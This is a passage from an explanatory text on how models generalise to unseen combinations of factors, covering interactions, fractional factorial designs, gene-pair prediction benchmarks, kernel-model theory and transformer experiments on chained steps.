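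A larger table can reveal that the factors interact. Wherever training includes all four corners of a rectangle, the analyst can calculate that rectangle's interaction. If many of these interactions are close to zero, additivity becomes more plausible for the rest of the table. The L-shaped design provides no such check because it has no complete rectangle, so an additive model fits its seven cells perfectly. When a prediction needs a longer path through the table, its error combines the interactions of several rectangles, which may add up or cancel.

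Changing the scale sometimes removes an interaction, as switching to log odds did in the invented drug trial. It can't remove the interaction in the toy example, because varnish adds 10 minutes for a toy without a pattern and subtracts 25 for a toy with one. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the times also preserves this reversal.

### Allowing interactions up to a given order

Between the additive model and the lookup table lie models that allow interactions among a limited number of factors. If each factor has two values, coded as x = −1 and x = +1, any table can be written as

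y = base + Σ b(i) × x(i) + Σ b(i,j) × x(i) × x(j) + …

The first sum has a term for each factor, the second has a term for each pair, and later sums cover larger groups. The *order* of an interaction is the number of factors in it, and an order-limited model drops every term above a chosen order. With ten two-valued factors, the number of parameters depends heavily on the order chosen.

| Terms allowed | Parameters |
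|---|---|
| Single effects | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Also pairs | 11 + 45 = 56 |
| Also triples | 56 + 120 = 176 |
| All orders (full table) | 1,024 |

A model with pairs can predict an unseen combination of three values if training has shown enough about each pair. For three factors, setting the third-order interaction to zero gives

y(ABC) = y(AB) + y(AC) + y(BC) − y(A) − y(B) − y(C) + y(none)

where the letters list the factors that are switched on. This rule tolerates any interaction between two factors, but it needs seven observed cells where the rectangle rule needs three. With one noisy timing per cell, its variance is seven times that of a single timing, compared with three times for the rectangle rule.

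Adding an interaction term doesn't help with the varnished, patterned toy. It turns the model into a lookup table for these four cells, so the model makes no prediction for that toy instead of a wrong one.

### Effects that the data cannot tell apart

Experimenters who can't run every combination run a fraction of them, and the fraction they choose determines which effects they can separate. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the example of a floor wax with five ingredients, A to E, each at a low or high level. The full experiment has 32 runs, but the plan uses only eight, one for each combination of A, B and C. D is high when B and C are at the same level, and low otherwise. A similar rule based on A, B and C sets the level of E.

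Suppose the wax scores 6 points higher on average in the runs with high D. D itself may add the 6 points. But B and C match in exactly those runs, so D may do nothing and the matching levels of B and C may add the 6 points instead. Statisticians call effects that a design cannot separate *aliases*. Repeating the same eight runs would not show which explanation is right.

However, the two explanations' predictions differ for other combinations. In 16 of the 24 combinations that the experiment leaves out, either D is high while B and C differ, or D is low while B and C match. For each of these 16, the predictions are 6 points apart.

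More runs allow a better choice of aliases. A course chapter with the same title, *Fractional factorial designs*, gives the usual plan for five factors in 16 runs. This plan aliases each single effect with the interaction of the other four factors, and each pair interaction with the interaction of the other three. An analyst who assumes that interactions of three or more factors are negligible can then estimate 16 parameters from the 16 runs: the base, all five single effects and all ten pair interactions.

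Most training sets are also fractions of a larger table, but nobody has designed them or listed their aliases. In the diagonal design for toys, every red toy is a star and every star is red, so even the single effects of colour and shape are aliases of each other.

### How common are interactions?

*Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) analysed 113 data sets from published experiments. About 41% of the single-factor effects were active, meaning large enough to stand out from the noise, compared with about 11% of the two-factor interactions. Three-factor interactions were active even less often. Active interactions were more common between factors whose individual effects were active.

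This supports the habit of ignoring high-order terms, but it doesn't make the additive model safe. Ten factors form 45 pairs. At a rate of 11%, about five of them would interact, slightly more than the four single effects expected to be active. The rates come from experiments on factors that researchers had chosen to study, so they may differ for other kinds of data.

If only a few interactions matter, a learner could look for those few, however many factors each one involves. In *Synthetic Combinations*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar (2023) built a method on this assumption for cases where many people each respond to combinations of treatments or products. With N people and p options that can each be present or absent, there are N × 2^p outcomes to predict. They assume that each person's responses involve at most s non-zero terms in the expansion above, and that the table of these terms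 across people has a low rank r.

The method starts with people who have varied data, called donors. For each donor, it fits the expansion with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and then predicts the donor's response to every combination. It then fills in the responses of people with less data as weighted sums of the donors' responses, just as Anna's missing film rating came from Ben's and Carla's.

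Using both assumptions greatly reduces the data required. With 1,000 people (N), 20 options (p) and ten non-zero terms per person (s), there are about a billion outcomes. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on r, the Lasso alone needs on the order of N × s² × p = 2 million observations. Low-rank completion alone needs about N + 2^p = 1.05 million, because at least one person has to try each combination. Together they need about N + s² × p = 3,000. Agarwal and colleagues found that both assumptions roughly held in a real set of users' ratings of groups of films, and that the combined method predicted those ratings better than either method alone.

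The donors' data must still be enough to separate each non-zero term from the others. As before, a new combination's string must be a weighted sum of strings already tried, but each string now has a +1 or −1 for every term that is non-zero for that donor. If all four terms of a two-by-two table are non-zero, the fourth cell's string is not a weighted sum of the other three, so assuming few interactions can't recover the 40-minute toy.

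### Predicting the effect of changing two genes

Biologists can now increase the activity of chosen genes in a cell and measure how the activity of all its other genes changes. There are far too many pairs of genes to test, so several groups have trained neural networks to predict the effects of untested pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with simple addition.

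The team used data from an experiment by Norman and colleagues on a line of human leukaemia cells. The data covered changes to 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes, along with untreated cells, and gave the activity of 19,264 genes in each condition on a logarithmic scale. The team trained the models on all the single-gene changes and a random half of the pairs, tested their predictions on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. Five of the models were *foundation models*, which had first trained on large collections of cell data. Three of these were not designed for this task, so the team added a linear layer to turn their output into predictions. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were designed to predict the effects of such changes.

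One baseline, "no change", always predicts the activity of untreated cells. The other, the additive baseline, applies the rectangle rule by adding the activities measured after each single change and subtracting the activity of untreated cells.

Neither baseline uses data on pairs, but all seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. Error here is the distance between predicted and actual activity for the 1,000 most active genes. The result was the same for other sets of genes and for a correlation-based measure.

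Addition did well partly because most of the table was close to additive. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear interactions in 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. In 2.3% of all combinations, the pair had a smaller effect than the sum of its parts, which they call buffering, and in 0.6% it had a larger one, which they call synergy. In the remaining interactions, the two single effects had opposite signs.

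The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, and none of the deep models found them better than the "no change" baseline did. The team counted a model as predicting an interaction when its output differed from the additive prediction by more than a threshold, which they varied. The "no change" baseline differs most from the additive prediction where the single effects are large, so it flags many cases of buffering without having learned anything about pairs. The deep models also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and when they did they were usually wrong.

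### Replies and newer models

The main reply concerned the measures of error. Most genes hardly respond to a given change, so a model can get a low average error by predicting almost no change anywhere. *Diversity by Design* (2025) had already proposed giving more weight to the genes that respond. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 measures on 14 data sets and found that common ones, including mean squared error, often fail to separate good predictions from uninformative ones. On better measures, deep models beat the untreated average, the overall average and a linear model. They beat the additive baseline only "in some cases", which leaves much of the result for gene pairs unrefuted.

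In their workshop slides, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) accept that every measure, including their own, has weaknesses. For example, looking only at the genes that change most leaves out all the negative cases, so a model isn't penalised for predicting changes in genes that don't respond. They consider the ability to find truly non-additive genes a relevant measure, and had included it in their comparison.

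Larger comparisons in 2026 found similar results for the older models. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets. For pairs with at least one gene seen in training, additive and linear baselines often beat more complex models, and fine-tuned foundation models underestimated synergy. A network called PerturbNet was much better than the others at identifying which genes respond, so the ranking of methods depended on what was being predicted.

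Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, compared several predictors with addition on the Norman data and on a second set of gene pairs. The table gives the average absolute error over all genes and the number of test cases in which each model beat addition.

| Model | Norman data: error | Beat addition | Second set: error | Beat addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.0142 | – | 0.0190 | – |
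| Ridge regression | 0.0118 | 60 of 75 | 0.0187 | 18 of 44 |
| CPA | 0.0175 | 11 of 75 | 0.0192 | 29 of 44 |
| scGPT (foundation model) | 0.0224 | 6 of 75 | 0.0209 | 13 of 44 |
| GEARS | 0.0336 | 0 of 75 | 0.0512 | 0 of 44 |

Ridge regression, a linear method, had the lowest error on both sets. Gao also found that GEARS's error for a pair tended to increase with its distance from the additive prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on the Norman data. This is partly arithmetic, because when the additive prediction is close to the truth, any prediction far from it must also be far from the truth. Distance from the additive prediction was a much poorer guide to error on the 20 genes that responded most.

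Gao's figures also suggest that interactions are larger than the 4% rate implies. In the Norman data, departures from additivity, summed over all genes, came to 68% of the total effect. That sum probably includes a lot of measurement noise, whereas the 4% counts only statistically clear departures.

Two models from late 2026 do beat addition on the Norman data by several measures. Both keep an additive or step-by-step rule for combining genes but apply it inside a nonlinear model of the cell. Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, represent a cell as a system in which genes raise or lower each other's activity until the system settles into a steady state. Each altered gene has a learned vector. For a pair, the model adds the two vectors, uses the sum to change the rules of the system, and calculates the new steady state, so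 the pair's predicted effect need not equal the sum of the two single-gene effects.

Lorch and colleagues trained their model on single genes and some of the pairs. They scored it mainly on how well it reproduced the distribution of responses across individual cells, for the 20 genes that responded most. The model improved on an additive baseline most clearly when a pair had an effect that neither gene's own effect suggested. It did about as well as the baseline when one gene's effect dominated or the two genes had similar effects. Its advantage was also smaller when they scored only the average response.

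In *OCCAM*, Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) trained a network only on changes to single genes, and used 20 gene pairs to decide when to stop training. To predict the effect of changing two genes, the network calculates the cell's state after the first change, applies the second change to that state, and averages the results of the two possible orders. On 111 unseen pairs, its average error was 0.01225, compared with 0.01465 for adding the two single-gene effects. Its predicted changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.853, compared with 0.833 for addition.

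The gain in correlation was twice as large for the least additive pairs (0.026) as for the most additive ones (0.013), which fits the idea that the network captures some interactions. But the most additive pairs have little interaction to predict, so some of the gain probably comes from smoothing out noise in the single-gene measurements, which addition leaves in its predictions. The network also had information that addition doesn't use, including descriptions of the genes and the sequences of the proteins they encode. Addition was still better at making predictions that matched the right pair more closely than the other pairs. Bendidi and colleagues did not test combinations of three or more genes.

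## Why can a network fit every training case and still fail on new combinations?

The additive model gets the varnished, patterned toy wrong because its formula has no term for the interaction. A large neural network can fit any table of training cases, including the interactions, and still predict an unseen combination as if the factors added up. The clearest explanation comes from *kernel models*, simplified networks that can be analysed exactly.

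### A fixed representation with a trained readout

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activities of its hidden units, called the *representation*. Its output is a weighted sum of these numbers, called the *readout*. Ordinary training adjusts both. In a kernel model, training adjusts only the readout. The representation stays fixed, for example because the hidden units keep their random starting weights, so training amounts to linear regression on a large set of fixed features.

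The readout weights start at zero, and every training step adds multiples of the training cases' representations to them. The prediction for an input x therefore takes the form

f(x) = c1 × K(x, x1) + c2 × K(x, x2) + … + cn × K(x, xn)

where x1 to xn are the training cases and training determines the coefficients c1 to cn. The kernel K measures how similar two representations are, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A kernel model thus predicts a new case entirely from its similarity to the training cases.

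Some real networks behave almost like this. A very wide network has so many weights that it can fit the data by changing each one only slightly. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that as the layers become infinitely wide under the standard scaling, the weights barely move and training becomes equivalent to kernel regression. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) named this "lazy training" and showed that, with suitable scaling, almost any model can be trained this way.

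Lavie and colleagues add that practical networks often operate far from this limit. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small new task, can come closer to it. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that fine-tuning often followed kernel dynamics when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word.

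### What a kernel model predicts for an unseen combination

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out how kernel models generalise to new combinations. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share, so the models can generalise only from shared values. For example, a red star is as similar to a blue star as to a red circle, and red is no closer to orange than to blue. If the assumption holds for the inputs, it also holds for the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network with random weights.

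For toys that differ in colour and shape, let the similarity be 1 for identical toys, S for toys with one value in common and 0 for toys with none. Suppose that training included red toys and stars but no red star. The red star has similarity S to every red toy and every star in training, and 0 to all the others, so

f(red star) = S × (sum of coefficients of red toys) + S × (sum of coefficients of stars)

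The first term depends only on red and the second only on star, so the prediction is additive whatever answers the model learned in training.

If training does include a red star, that toy counts in both sums, which gives it a weight of 2S. Its similarity to itself is 1, so the formula needs another term, (1 − 2S) times the toy's own coefficient. This term applies to only one cell of the table, so it can fit any interaction there. The model can therefore fit every training case, but unseen cells have no such term. The model is additive at S = 0.5 and a lookup table at S = 0, and values of S in between place it between these extremes.

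With more factors, the model can also use partial combinations. Its prediction for an unseen small red star can include a value for "red star" if training contained a red star of another size. The general theorem is that the prediction for any input is a sum of values, one for each factor value and each partial combination that the input shares with some training case. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*.

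### Which tasks this allows

The theorem separates tasks a kernel model can in principle generalise on from tasks it can't. *Symbolic addition* is in the first group. Each factor value stands for a hidden number, and the right answer is the sum of these numbers, so the task has the same form as the model's prediction.

A model can also generalise when the context decides which factor matters. Suppose an inspector passes or fails indoor toys by colour alone and outdoor toys by shape alone. No sum of single effects can express this rule, but a sum over pairs can. Each pair of setting and colour has a value that gives the verdict for indoor toys and is zero for outdoor ones. Each pair of setting and shape has a value that does the reverse. The model can then correctly classify a toy whose colour and shape never occurred together in training, as long as each occurred in both settings.

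The model needs to have seen those pairs in training. Suppose several labels all mean "indoor", but one of them never appeared with red in training. A person who had worked out that the labels mean the same thing could still judge a red toy with that label. A kernel model can't apply the rule because it has no value for that pair.

*Transitive equivalence* is impossible for a kernel model. Items A, B and C belong to one hidden group and D, E and F to another, and the task is to tell whether two items belong to the same group. Someone who learns that A matches B and B matches C can infer that A matches C. Suppose that the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all missing from training. Predictions for unseen pairs are additive, so

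f(A,C) + f(D,F) = f(A,F) + f(D,C)

A correct model would give a positive number to each matching pair on the left and a negative number to each mismatched pair on the right, so the two sides couldn't be equal.

A model can generalise to new pairs in a similar-looking task, ranking items, because it can give each item a score and subtract one score from the other. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, fine-tuned language models with one to four billion parameters on which of two neighbouring teams in a ranking was likely to win. The models generalised to teams further apart, but when one training result contradicted the ranking, several made the systematic errors that kernel theory predicts.

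### The memorisation leak

A kernel model can give the wrong answer even on a task that suits it. In symbolic addition with two factors, for example, each factor has nine values that stand for the numbers −4 to 4. Training covers every pair that contains a 0, which is one full row and one full column of the table, or 17 of its 81 cells. An additive model could fill in the other 64 cells exactly. A kernel model fits the same 17 cells but predicts sums too close to zero.

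The error comes from the way training divides up each answer. Many settings of the readout fit the data, and gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The pair (3, 0) has the answer 3. The model can store part of this, u, under the value 3 and the rest, 3 − u, under the exact pair. The cost in squared weights is

u²/S + (3 − u)²/(1 − 2S)

and it is lowest when the two parts are in the ratio S to 1 − 2S. With S = 0.4 the ratio is 2 to 1, so the model stores 2 under the value 3 and 1 under the pair. For the training case the parts add up to 3, as they should. For the unseen pair (3, 3) the model has only the parts stored under the single values, and it predicts 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 6. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*.

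More training data reduces the leak. If training covers four full rows and columns, the value 3 occurs with four partners in each position. Whatever the model stores under the value serves all four cases, whereas it has to store the remainder four times, once for each pair. Storing more under the value is therefore cheaper. In general, the prediction for an unseen pair is the true sum multiplied by

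m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values whose rows and columns training covers completely. The formula holds if these p values average zero and so do all the values together. For a true sum of 6, it gives these predictions:

| Weight on each single value (S) | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The training answers contain no noise, so noise isn't why the model shrinks its predictions. Only S and p appear in the formula, so it doesn't matter whether the unseen numbers lie between the fully covered ones or beyond them.

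### Why very deep random networks become lookup tables

The value of S depends on the network's design. If the input is the toy example's string of 0s and 1s, S starts at 0.5. The input then passes through wide, random layers of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. S is about 0.43 after one layer and 0.38 after two. With p = 1, a true sum of 6 comes out as about 4.5 with one layer and 3.6 with two.

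S keeps falling because each random layer makes all the inputs more alike. Toys that share a colour end up with almost the same similarity as toys that share nothing. The difference between the two shrinks faster than the difference between either one and the similarity of identical toys, so the kernel eventually reflects little more than whether two inputs are identical. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that as the number of random ReLU layers grows, the weight on the full combination approaches 1 and all other weights approach 0. In that limit, the model fits its training data but has no weight on the parts that a new combination shares with the training cases.

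Earlier work reached a similar result in a different way. With some settings of the random initial weights, each layer moves similar inputs further apart. *Order and Chaos* (2019) shows that in this "chaotic" regime the normalised kernel of a very deep network tends to 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others, so training is fast but generalisation is limited. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that predictions for unseen inputs then shrink to zero exponentially with depth. These results apply to very wide networks that stay close to their random starting point, so they don't mean that every deep network becomes a lookup table.

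### The shortcut bias

A second kind of error arises when a factor happens to predict the answer in the training data. Suppose the inspector's toys come in six colours and six shapes, and three of the colours and three of the shapes are good enough to pass. With the two settings, indoor and outdoor, there are 72 combinations. The hardest version of the task leaves the 18 combinations with a bad colour and a good shape out of the training data.

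In the remaining 54 combinations, most indoor toys have a good colour and most outdoor toys have a bad shape, so the crude rule "indoor toys pass and outdoor toys fail" is right for 36 of them, or two thirds. It is wrong for all 18 combinations that were left out, because an indoor toy with a bad colour fails and an outdoor toy with a good shape passes.

A kernel model can fit the training set by following the crude rule and storing corrections for the exact combinations where the rule fails. It can also fit the set by using setting-colour and setting-shape pairs, which give the right answers for new combinations too. Which solution it learns again depends on the size of the readout weights each requires. When Lippl and Stachenfeld varied the representation, each model got either all or none of the new combinations right. On the hardest version, the models succeeded only if the representation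 gave pairs a high weight relative to single values. That relative weight depends on the number of layers and the type of hidden unit.

Leaving out fewer combinations weakens the shortcut. In an easier version that omits only four pairs of colour and shape in both settings, the crude rule is right for 36 of 64 training cases (56%), and a much wider range of representations leads to the correct answers.

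A shortcut can make an extra training example harmful. Suppose there are two colours and two shapes, the correct answer is +1 for a star and −1 for a circle, whatever the colour, and S is 0.4. A model trained on a red star and a red circle predicts −0.67 for a blue circle, because it memorises part of each answer for the specific colour-shape pair. Adding a correctly labelled blue star to the training data weakens the prediction to −0.47, because the new example links blue to +1. An additive model trained on the same three examples would predict exactly −1.

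### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then tested the theory on image networks whose layers could all change during training. Each input combined several images, and each image's category served as a factor value. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits. They used small photographs of animals and vehicles to train ResNets (deep convolutional networks with connections that skip layers) and vision transformers (which use attention to combine information from different parts of the input).

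The networks' average responses to new combinations closely matched a sum of values for the single categories and the partial combinations seen in training. For the convolutional networks on the context task, this sum explained more than 95% of the variance in responses. These networks could in principle have computed many other functions, so the result substantially supports the theory.

In symbolic addition, all three types of network predicted sums that were roughly proportional to the true ones but too close to zero, which fits a memorisation leak. Larger training sets reduced the shrinkage, and so did placing the images further apart. The team expected distance to help because a convolutional unit takes input from only a small patch, and a unit whose patch covers parts of two digits is likely to respond to the pair. Distance mattered much less in vision transformers. Adding fully connected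 layers to the convolutional networks made them generalise worse, as the team also predicted.

In the context task, all three types did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest one. Guessing would give a score of about 50%, so a lower score suggests that the network had learned the shortcut.

The theory also missed in several places:

- The formula for m didn't give the right amount of shrinkage for the convolutional networks. Their similarities between inputs changed substantially during training, so they weren't kernel models.
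- With four fully covered rows and columns, the convolutional networks shrank their predictions more when the unseen numbers lay beyond the covered ones. By the formula, this should make no difference.
- Simpler ReLU networks that started with very small weights had no leak when training covered the rows and columns of −4 and 4, so that all the unseen numbers lay in between. When it covered −2 and 2 instead, they were exact only between those two numbers.
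- A further test used representations from 1,800 existing models trained to separate the shape, size and position of simple figures. Readouts from them were largely additive when averaged over many versions of the task, but a higher S didn't reduce the error on symbolic addition.

The theory therefore describes the form of these networks' predictions better than it describes the size of their errors.

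### Training data in which one input never varies

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, asked a related question about inputs that are each +1 or −1. Suppose the correct answer is

x1 × x2 + x1 × x3 × x4

but x1 is +1 in every training case. The simpler formula x2 + x3 × x4 then fits the training data equally well, as do infinitely many others. When x1 is −1, the correct answer changes sign and the simpler formula's answer doesn't, so its prediction is the exact negative of the right one.

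They proved that a kernel model with random hidden units learns the simplest formula that fits the training cases, under certain conditions on the units. The simplest formula is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the terms of highest order, with ties decided by the next order down, and so on. They call it the *minimum-degree interpolator*, where "interpolator" means a formula that fits every training case exactly.

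The size of the readout weights again explains this. With d inputs, a product of k of them requires squared readout weights on the order of d^k. With 100 inputs, x2 alone requires about 100 and x1 × x2 about 10,000, so the model reaches the smallest weights by dropping x1. The proof assumes that the answer depends on only a few inputs, and its result becomes exact as the total number of inputs and hidden units grows.

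A frozen input is a case of an unseen value, like the turquoise toy, but the same result covers unseen combinations. Let three voters each vote +1 or −1, with the majority deciding, and suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The simplest fit is then

(x1 + x2 + 2 × x3 − x1 × x3 − x2 × x3) / 2

The network gives the right outcome for every training case. But if the first two voters choose −1 and the third chooses +1, it gives +1, even though the majority chose −1.

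Another of their examples is a two-by-two table with a missing cell. The inputs x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1, the correct answer is x1 × x2, and training never includes the case where both are −1. The rectangle rule gives the simplest fit to the other three cells, x1 + x2 − 1, which predicts −3 for the missing cell instead of the correct +1.

In experiments with 15 inputs, a standard transformer learned functions very close to the simplest one that fit the training data, although the proof doesn't cover transformers. Networks with several fully connected layers also favoured simpler functions but kept part of the higher-order term. The preference sometimes disappeared. A transformer trained with one input held constant almost recovered the correct function when the answer was the product of four inputs and there were no others, but adding a few irrelevant inputs made it learn the simpler function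 again. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) found that several effects weaken the preference when inputs can take values other than +1 and −1.

Designers can sometimes prevent the failure if they know which inputs interact. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-by-two test with a default transformer, which scored 100% on the seen cases and 0% on the unseen ones. Adding an adjustable mask that steered the network's attention towards the relevant inputs from the start raised accuracy on the unseen cases to 100%. Building the same pattern into the initial attention weights left it at 0%, because training tended to erase the pattern. The mask also fixed the voting task, where the default network had scored 60% on unseen cases. In a fourth task, it reduced the error by about two thirds.

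### Networks that change their representations

The limits on kernel models come from their fixed representation, so a network that changes its representation during training can avoid them. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on transitive equivalence. Networks with large starting weights stayed close to the kernel regime and failed on new pairs. Very small starting weights are one of the conditions that lead training to change the representation, and networks that started with them classified the new pairs correctly.

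In the successful networks, each hidden unit had the same weights for all the items in a group. A unit with the same weights for A, B and C can respond to both A with B and B with C, and it then also responds correctly to A with C. Training from small weights tends to end with few active units, which makes it more likely that one unit handles several pairs. Convolutional networks trained on digit images did not generalise on the task when the digits overlapped completely, but improved as the digits moved apart.

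*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) found a similar difference when networks had to tell whether two symbols, each a random list of numbers, were the same. The networks were tested on symbols that had never appeared in training. Networks that changed their representations learned the task from few training symbols, and longer lists didn't make it harder. Lazy networks needed many more symbols, and according to the paper's theory, the number could grow with the square of the list's length.

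Changing the representation doesn't remove every failure. On the hardest version of the context task, the ReLU networks with very small starting weights still learned the shortcut and got the new combinations wrong.

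## When can a transformer answer a new chain of known steps?

In many tasks, the inputs combine through an intermediate result that never appears in the data. Suppose the wood and colour of a toy determine which varnish it gets, and the varnish and drying method determine how many hours it takes to dry. The workshop logs everything except the varnish. The task then has the form

t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

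where x1 is the wood, x2 the colour and x3 the drying method. The first step, f1, gives the varnish, and the second, f2, gives the drying time t. With 50 possible values for each input and for the varnish, a lookup table for the whole task has 125,000 cells, but the two steps need only 2,500 each. A learner that finds the hidden step can therefore answer many questions it has never seen.

Several groups have tested whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, find such steps. They mostly train small transformers from scratch, so they know exactly which chains the training data contain.

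### Swapping one pair for another

Here is part of the workshop's log, in hours:

| | Shelf | Fan | Oven | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red pine | 9 | 5 | ? | ? |
| Blue oak | 9 | 5 | 2 | ? |
| Green pine | ? | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Red oak | 7 | ? | 4 | 8 |

Red pine and blue oak share neither wood nor colour, but they took equally long on the shelf and under the fan. They probably get the same varnish, in which case red pine will take 2 hours in the oven, as blue oak did. The rectangle rule for additive tables, applied to red pine and red oak, would wrongly predict 9 + 4 − 7 = 6 hours.

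Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a definition in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Two fragments of an input are *functionally k-equivalent* if they share at least k contexts in the training data and produce the same output in every context they share. Here the fragments are pairs of wood and colour, and the contexts are drying methods. Red pine and blue oak are equivalent at k = 2, and so are blue oak and green pine, which agree under the fan and in the oven.

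The *substitution graph* has a point for every possible input and a link between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The *k-coverage* of a training set is the set of all inputs connected to at least one training case by a path of links. Red pine and green pine share only one context, but both are equivalent to blue oak. A path therefore leads from red pine under the lamp, through blue oak under the lamp, to green pine under the lamp, which took 6 hours.

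At k = 2, coverage includes four of the five missing cells, all except red oak under the fan. Red oak's result differs from every other pair's in at least one case, so no other pair can be swapped in for it to get the answer. At k = 3, no two pairs are equivalent, so coverage includes only the training cases.

Coverage, like the connectedness of an additive table, depends only on the data, so an analyst can compute it before training. It limits only learners that rely on such swaps. A learner could still answer questions outside coverage if it found some other regularity, for example that the order of f1's two inputs doesn't affect the result.

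The kernel models described earlier can't make these swaps, because red pine and blue oak share no values. A network has to change its representation during training until it represents the two pairs similarly.

### How many agreements a transformer needs

Chang and colleagues tested this with 50 symbols and two steps whose entries were filled in at random, so the network had no regularity to use except equivalence. They made 70% of each step's entries available for training, which allows about 61,000 chains, and trained a 96-million-parameter transformer on 10,000 of them. They then tested it on unseen chains whose two steps had each occurred in training, and separately on chains with at least one step that had not.

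Even 5,000 training chains would have put every question in the first test within coverage at k = 1, so a learner that relied on a single agreement could in principle have answered them all. But the transformer's accuracy rose with the number of agreements behind each question. It learned chains with many agreements much faster, and chains with few still lagged behind after up to 50,000 passes through the data. On chains with an unseen step, its accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50.

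A rough count for this design suggests why one agreement is weak evidence that two pairs have the same hidden result. With 10,000 training chains, a typical pair agrees at least once, and never disagrees, with about 21 other pairs that have the same hidden result and about 12 that have a different one and match by coincidence. Requiring two agreements leaves about 8 pairs with the same result and, on average, fewer than 0.1 with a different one.

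Inside the network, pairs with the same hidden result came to have similar vectors, which clustered more tightly when there were more agreements. Replacing a pair's vector with one from a pair with a different hidden result tended to change the network's answer accordingly, so the clusters help produce the answer. But the vectors didn't resemble the network's vectors for output symbols, so methods that try to read a network's intermediate results as words could miss them entirely.

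Coverage also helps to explain why rare combinations are difficult. If a pair appears in training with only one value of the third input, it can share at most one context with any other pair, so it can't reach two agreements, however large the rest of the data set is. Repeating the known example doesn't help, because new examples would have to show the pair in contexts where other pairs with the same hidden result already appear. A question about a rare pair may involve only familiar steps and still be outside coverage for practical purposes.

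Chang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason language models struggle with the *long tail*, the many kinds of cases that are each rare but together make up much of the data. They sampled their training chains evenly, so their experiments support this suggestion only indirectly.

### How the data requirement grows with the vocabulary

How many training chains does a learner need before coverage includes every unseen chain of seen steps? Let n be the number of symbols and N the number of training chains. Chang and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, a learner that relies on k-coverage needs about

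N = n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

This many chains are enough with high probability when n is large. For k of 2 or more, they also prove that fewer are not enough for some tasks of this form.

The exponent comes from a short calculation. Each of the n³ possible inputs appears in training with probability p = N/n³. About n pairs lead to each hidden result, and two such pairs share n × p² contexts on average. When this average is small, the chance that they share k contexts is roughly (n × p²)^k. Each pair needs at least one partner among about n candidates, so n × (n × p²)^k must be about 1. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives the formula.

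| Learner | Exponent | Data needed when the vocabulary doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts 1 agreement | 2.00 | 4.0 times as much |
| Needs 2 agreements | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| Needs 3 agreements | 2.33 | 5.0 times |
| Needs very many agreements | close to 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Full lookup table | 3.00 | 8.0 times |

To compare this with real networks, the researchers looked for the smallest training set that let a network reach 99% accuracy on unseen chains within 100 passes of fitting its training data. They repeated the search for vocabularies of 50 to 200 symbols. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies the data needed by about 4.8, compared with 8 for a full table.

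With 50 symbols, the network went from failure to complete success at around 20,000 training chains, about a third of all possible chains. If the same exponent holds up to 200 symbols, the network would need about 460,000 chains at that size, or about 12% of those possible. Sharing therefore saves a larger proportion of the data as the vocabulary grows, but the number of chains needed still rises steeply.

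Larger networks didn't need less data in this sense. The exponent was 2.13 with 68 million parameters, 2.26 with 96 million and 2.28 with 1.5 billion. Mamba, a network design without attention, also had an exponent between 2 and 2.5. Chains of three steps had exponents of about 2.5 to 2.6 at all three sizes.

The exponent of 2.26 isn't measured precisely enough to show that transformers need two agreements. The true threshold for each vocabulary could be as low as three quarters of the measured one, and an error of that size at one end of the range would shift the exponent noticeably. The accuracy results also suggest that evidence has a gradual effect, with no fixed cut-off.

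### When one input acts along two paths

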